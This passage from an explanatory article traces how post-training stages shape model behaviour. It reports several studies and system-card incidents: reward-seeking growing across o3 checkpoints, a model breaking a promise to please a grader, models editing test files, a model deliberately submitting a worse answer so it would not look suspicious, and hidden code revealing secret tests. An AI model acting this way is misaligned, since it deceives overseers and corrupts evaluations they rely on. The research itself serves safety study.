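reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses that fell below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. If the same rate held in training, Meta rewarded almost half of the unsafe answers to untagged prompts for helpfulness alone. Outsiders can identify this weakness only because Meta disclosed the rule.

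### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses much less. It names RLHF as the fine-tuning method but gives no further details about the data, computing or training method, citing competition and safety.

The GPT-4 Technical Report compares the base model with the post-trained one. On multiple-choice exam questions, the two did about equally well on average, but they differed in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers 70% probability, about 70% of them are right. The base model was highly calibrated on part of the MMLU exam, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

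The formula for the RLHF optimum shows how a model's confidence can change while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a base model gives one answer 70% probability and another 30%, and these match how often each is correct. If the reward model scores the likelier answer 2 points higher and the KL coefficient is 1, the odds for that answer rise from 2.3 to about 17, and its probability rises to about 95%. The model still picks the same answer and is still right 70% of the time, so it is now overconfident by about 25 percentage points.

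OpenAI compared GPT-4 only before and after post-training, so its result cannot show which stage worsened calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests three public checkpoints from one family: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with SFT, and one with SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Next-token training discourages overconfidence because its expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, and the DPO loss lacks this property. This makes preference training the more likely cause in GPT-4 too, although the study covers one small model family and measures confidence in the meaning of an answer, not in a multiple-choice letter.

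The GPT-4 report also shows a few answers from an "early GPT-4" beside the launch version's. The early model gave instructions for making a dangerous chemical and an overview of how to make a bomb, while the launch version refused both requests. But the early model refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, and the launch version answered. The early model introduced itself as an AI model developed by OpenAI, so it was almost certainly not a plain base model. Further training apparently made GPT-4 refuse more in some areas and less in others.

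Three examples can't provide a rate, and the rates in the report instead compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often and wrote toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. The two have different base models, so these figures don't isolate the effect of GPT-4's safety training.

"Early" can also refer to more than one checkpoint. A LessWrong discussion, *gpt 4*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it gave an outside tester, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), "multiple versions" of GPT-4. ARC could not fine-tune them and never had the final version. The early GPT-4 that ran in Bing may have been yet another version.

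OpenAI did reveal one part of the reward. During RLHF, GPT-4 classifiers used written rubrics to sort responses into categories such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, and disallowed content. These scores supplemented the ordinary reward. The report mentions choosing weights for the scores but does not give the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much a refusal was rewarded compared with a helpful answer.

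### Branching pipelines since DeepSeek-R1

The idea that a chat model is the last in a single line of checkpoints fits recent models less well. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture on post-training, summarises the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight reasoning model from January 2025. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without SFT, then used R1-Zero to seed reasoning behaviour for the main run. R1 went through SFT on reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning, a second round of SFT on selected samples, and a final round of reinforcement learning.

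R1-Zero is therefore more like a sibling of R1 than an earlier checkpoint, so comparing the two cannot show what any one of R1's four stages did.

Some 2026 models are trained with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which a developer trains several specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then trains a single student to imitate them. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that use it. The student may have learned a habit from a teacher that is not among the student's own checkpoints.

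Reinforcement learning has also become a much larger part of training. Lambert estimates that, on balance, it now uses more computing than pretraining, with around a million training environments. For one model, Beam, the developer used 6,144 processors for just under four weeks of pretraining and about 10,500 of the same type for four weeks of reinforcement learning, which is at least 1.7 times as much computing. A checkpoint saved before reinforcement learning now lacks over half of the training computation, so it is less reasonable to assume, as people could with the two GPT-4 versions, that the base model contains nearly all the ability. Lambert also doubts that a "true base model", with little ability to reason step by step, still exists even inside the labs.

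### Separating the grader's wishes from the developer's

In reinforcement learning, a grader is the reward model or set of tests that scores a model's responses. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developer intends, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The second strategy is called reward-seeking. Both strategies usually produce the same behavior in training, because developers try to build graders that reward what they want.

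*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, describes a way to separate them. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint to give them opposite "beliefs" about the grader. One copy was trained on documents describing a world in which the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy was trained on matching documents with the preferences swapped. If the model follows the grader, its code should change from one copy to the other in the direction of the grader's preference, and if it follows the leadership, in the opposite direction.

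A language model wrote the documents, which include memos, news articles, academic papers and training manuals. About 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, covered each authority's preference, so each copy trained on about 20 million tokens. The documents describe what people or graders prefer but never show an AI model responding to those preferences. Otherwise the copies could simply have imitated the behaviour they read about.

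Putting the same claims in a prompt would have taken far fewer resources, but a capable model might not accept them because they were false and often absurd. It might also identify the conflict as a test, as GPT-5.5 did in one example.

An earlier version of the method failed because it changed only one authority's preference. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents in which EU law requires a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. Giving two authorities opposing preferences removes this ambiguity.

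For a behaviour f, a grader G and another authority D, the measure is

gap = R( G wants f, D wants not-f ) − R( G wants not-f, D wants f )

where R is how often the copy does f. A positive gap means that the grader has more influence. For most comparisons, the researchers first converted each rate p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

They trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership, then tried the method on each. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other evaluations, it got the grader and leadership versions right, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think they had trained that version too weakly to overcome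 gpt-oss's existing lean. That is plausible, but it means a gap measured on one checkpoint is harder to trust than a change in the gap between two checkpoints.

### The trend across the o3 run

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from early to late in the reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so none of these checkpoints is the o3 that OpenAI released.

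They used three coding style choices with no right answer: whether to build lists with loops or a more compact notation, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to handle errors or let them stop the program. The four authorities they compared were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. That makes six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions, or 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

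On average across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew relative to each of the other three authorities between the early checkpoint and the late one. The estimated probability that it had grown was 1.000 in each case. The gaps among the other three changed comparatively little.

The rise was clear on the short Python tasks and on one evaluation about keeping a promise, but smaller and mixed on two others, one of which uses realistic programming exercises. The remaining ten evaluations put the coding task inside an ethical dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, although the researchers scored only the code's style. They included these ten because they expected ambiguous situations to make models reason more about grading. The 14-evaluation average may therefore overstate the trend in routine programming.

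Later checkpoints might also be better at learning from documents. The flat results for the other pairs are evidence against this, but not conclusive evidence, because a model that gives equal weight to users and leadership would show a small gap however well it had learned the documents. Højmark and colleagues tested this explanation separately, along with longer reasoning and several others, and found that none accounted for the rise.

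### Breaking a promise to please the grader

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the test using honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each copy did so.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Ratio of the odds |
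|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so sampling noise can explain very little of the difference between the checkpoints. In a second scenario, where the model has to falsify a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences, the gap was again small early and large late.

The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after fine-tuning on documents in which the grader rewards dishonesty, but it had done so about as often before it saw any documents. Fine-tuning on documents in which the grader rewards honesty lowered the rate to 9%. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because they mention honesty so often.

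The 9% is in some ways the more worrying number. A tester who saw only that copy would conclude that the model was fairly honest, but its honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader. In that version of the world, the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. A good score on an honesty test is weak evidence if the model behaves well because it expects honesty to be graded.

In one transcript, which the researchers describe as cherry-picked, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that keeping its word would make the tests fail, then made the promise and broke it. Models do not always state such reasoning. On evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the run mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so a developer who relied on reading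 the reasoning would miss some cases.

### Models trained to cheat on tests

As another check, Højmark and colleagues used two models that Redwood Research, a non-profit, had trained on coding tasks graded by unit tests. Both had learned to get high scores by editing the test files. If the method works, these models should depend more on the grader's preferences than the original models do.

| Model | Average gap in the grader's favour, original | After learning to cheat |
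|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures cover one style choice, between loops and compact notation, on the short Python tasks. The other two style choices and most of the other evaluations showed the same trend. Redwood's staff independently had the impression that gpt-oss had adopted reward-seeking more strongly than Kimi had. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something more general than one specific behavior.

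Both original models in this comparison have open weights, so other researchers could train their own cheating versions and repeat the experiment. To repeat the o3 results, they would need OpenAI to give them access to the checkpoints.

### How far the o3 result extends

The researchers stress that the trend comes from one run of one model family. Most of the tasks were short and simple, unlike the long projects that companies now give to AI agents. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might mean only that the documents had not had their intended effect. They also measured fine-tuned copies and assumed that the fine-tuning had changed nothing else that mattered. They compared only four authorities, and the model might give more weight to something they left out, such as OpenAI's published rules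 for model behaviour.

The late checkpoint's lack of safety training matters most for judging a deployed model. Safety training might have reduced the checkpoint's reward-seeking, or it might have taught the model that graders reward honesty, which would produce the same good behaviour as long as the model predicted that its answers would be checked. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the second outcome will become more common as models learn more about how they are trained, but their o3 experiments include no safety-trained checkpoint to test this. An obvious next step would be to run the same honesty test on the released o3.

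### Why reward-seeking might spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, tries to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, gives researchers a way to measure the training pressures on a trait. The researchers report verifying the framework in experiments across training pipelines and models.

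One hypothesis, from the forum post *Physics of RL*, is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A simple model of selection shows the intuition. Let q be the share of responses that have some trait, and let Δ be how much more reward they earn on average than the rest. The share then grows at the rate

dq/dt = q · (1 − q) · Δ

Suppose a trick earns an extra 0.5 points in one environment and nothing elsewhere, while thinking about the grader earns an extra 0.1 in every environment. With two environments, the trick has an average advantage of 0.25 and grows faster. With 100 environments, its average advantage is only 0.005, and the advantage of thinking about the grader is 20 times larger. A developer who adds environments to stop a model from learning narrow tricks could therefore end up favouring a general one.

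In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough extra variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out rarer. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in reward-seeking's starting probability requires about the same multiple of extra variety.

A trait's starting share also affects how fast it grows. In the equation above, a trait found in 10% of responses grows about nine times as fast as an equally rewarding trait found in 1%. *Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, calls this pattern "rich-get-richer". Geodesic therefore concentrates on what it calls the pre-RL alignment checkpoint, meaning the model's alignment-related traits after pretraining, midtraining and initial SFT but before heavy reinforcement learning. If this is right, a small difference at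 that checkpoint could matter more than a larger one near the end of training.

The o3 trend fits these ideas but does not test them, because the run did not vary how diverse the training was. Real models can also represent traits in ways that a single number q leaves out. To test the hypothesis about diversity, a developer would have to train the same starting model once on a few environments and once on many, using the same amount of compute, and then compare the checkpoints.

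### Snapshots in system cards

Anthropic's 2026 system cards contain related observations, several of which Højmark and colleagues summarise. Early in training, snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader might check and adjusted their answers to suit it. Even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it, a monitor of internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

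The meaning of that 5% depends on how often the monitor is wrong. If it catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the others, the true rate is about 4%. If it wrongly flags 5% of the others, the true rate could be zero. Readers need both error rates to compare a monitor's percentage with another model's.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes one incident in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A single case shows that the model could do this, but not how often it did.

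Anthropic reported that probes of Claude Fable 5's activations could distinguish environments that were easy to cheat in from those that were not, and that this distinction grew during training. Reasoning about graders that the model did not write down also increased. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is the strongest of the findings because it shows that the model was using the representation, not merely storing it. It also agrees with the o3 trend, but comes from a different company and method.

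OpenAI's models have produced similar evidence since the o3 research. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluation group METR found that the model had concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. On one of its standard set-ups, METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model. METR tested a nearly finished model, whereas the Opus 4.8 observations come from early snapshots that may differ a good deal from what customers use. Later training may have removed the behaviour or only its visible signs.

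### What developers leave out

A reader who wants to trace a behaviour to a stage of training usually needs several facts that developers seldom publish together:

- The training step of each checkpoint, and how often the developer saved one. "Early" could mean the first 1% of a run or the first 30%, and a behaviour can rise and fall between two widely spaced checkpoints, as power-seeking answers did in OLMo 3.
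- Whether the versions share a run. Anthropic's weekly models and Meta's V1 to V5 did not, and a distilled student has several ancestors.
- The mixture of rewards. Without the weights on safety, helpfulness and task success, nobody can tell whether a change in refusals was intended.
- How the developer chose the checkpoint it released, including how many candidates it rejected and on which tests.
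- The results of tests that found nothing, or that the developer stopped running.

Choosing a checkpoint for its high safety score can inflate that score, even when everyone is honest. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally safe, and random error shifts each one's measured score by about 2 points. The best of the ten will score about 3 points too high on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this bias. Meta got some of the same benefit by using human ratings after its automated scores. A system card could report both the original score and the retest score with little extra work.

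Missing results are harder to correct for. A reader might think there is a 30% chance that some bad behaviour grew during a run, and a 50% chance that the developer would report it if it did. If the system card doesn't mention the behaviour, the probability that it grew falls only to about 18%. Silence is stronger evidence that the behaviour didn't grow when the developer has promised in advance to publish that measurement for every model.

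Selective disclosure can also make the more open company look worse. Anthropic's cards describe grader speculation in early snapshots, but a rival that never examined its snapshots would have nothing to report. The number of incidents a company reports therefore depends on how hard it looked and how much it chose to publish, as well as how its models behaved. For a fair comparison, someone with access to both companies' models would need to run the same tests on checkpoints from the same stages.
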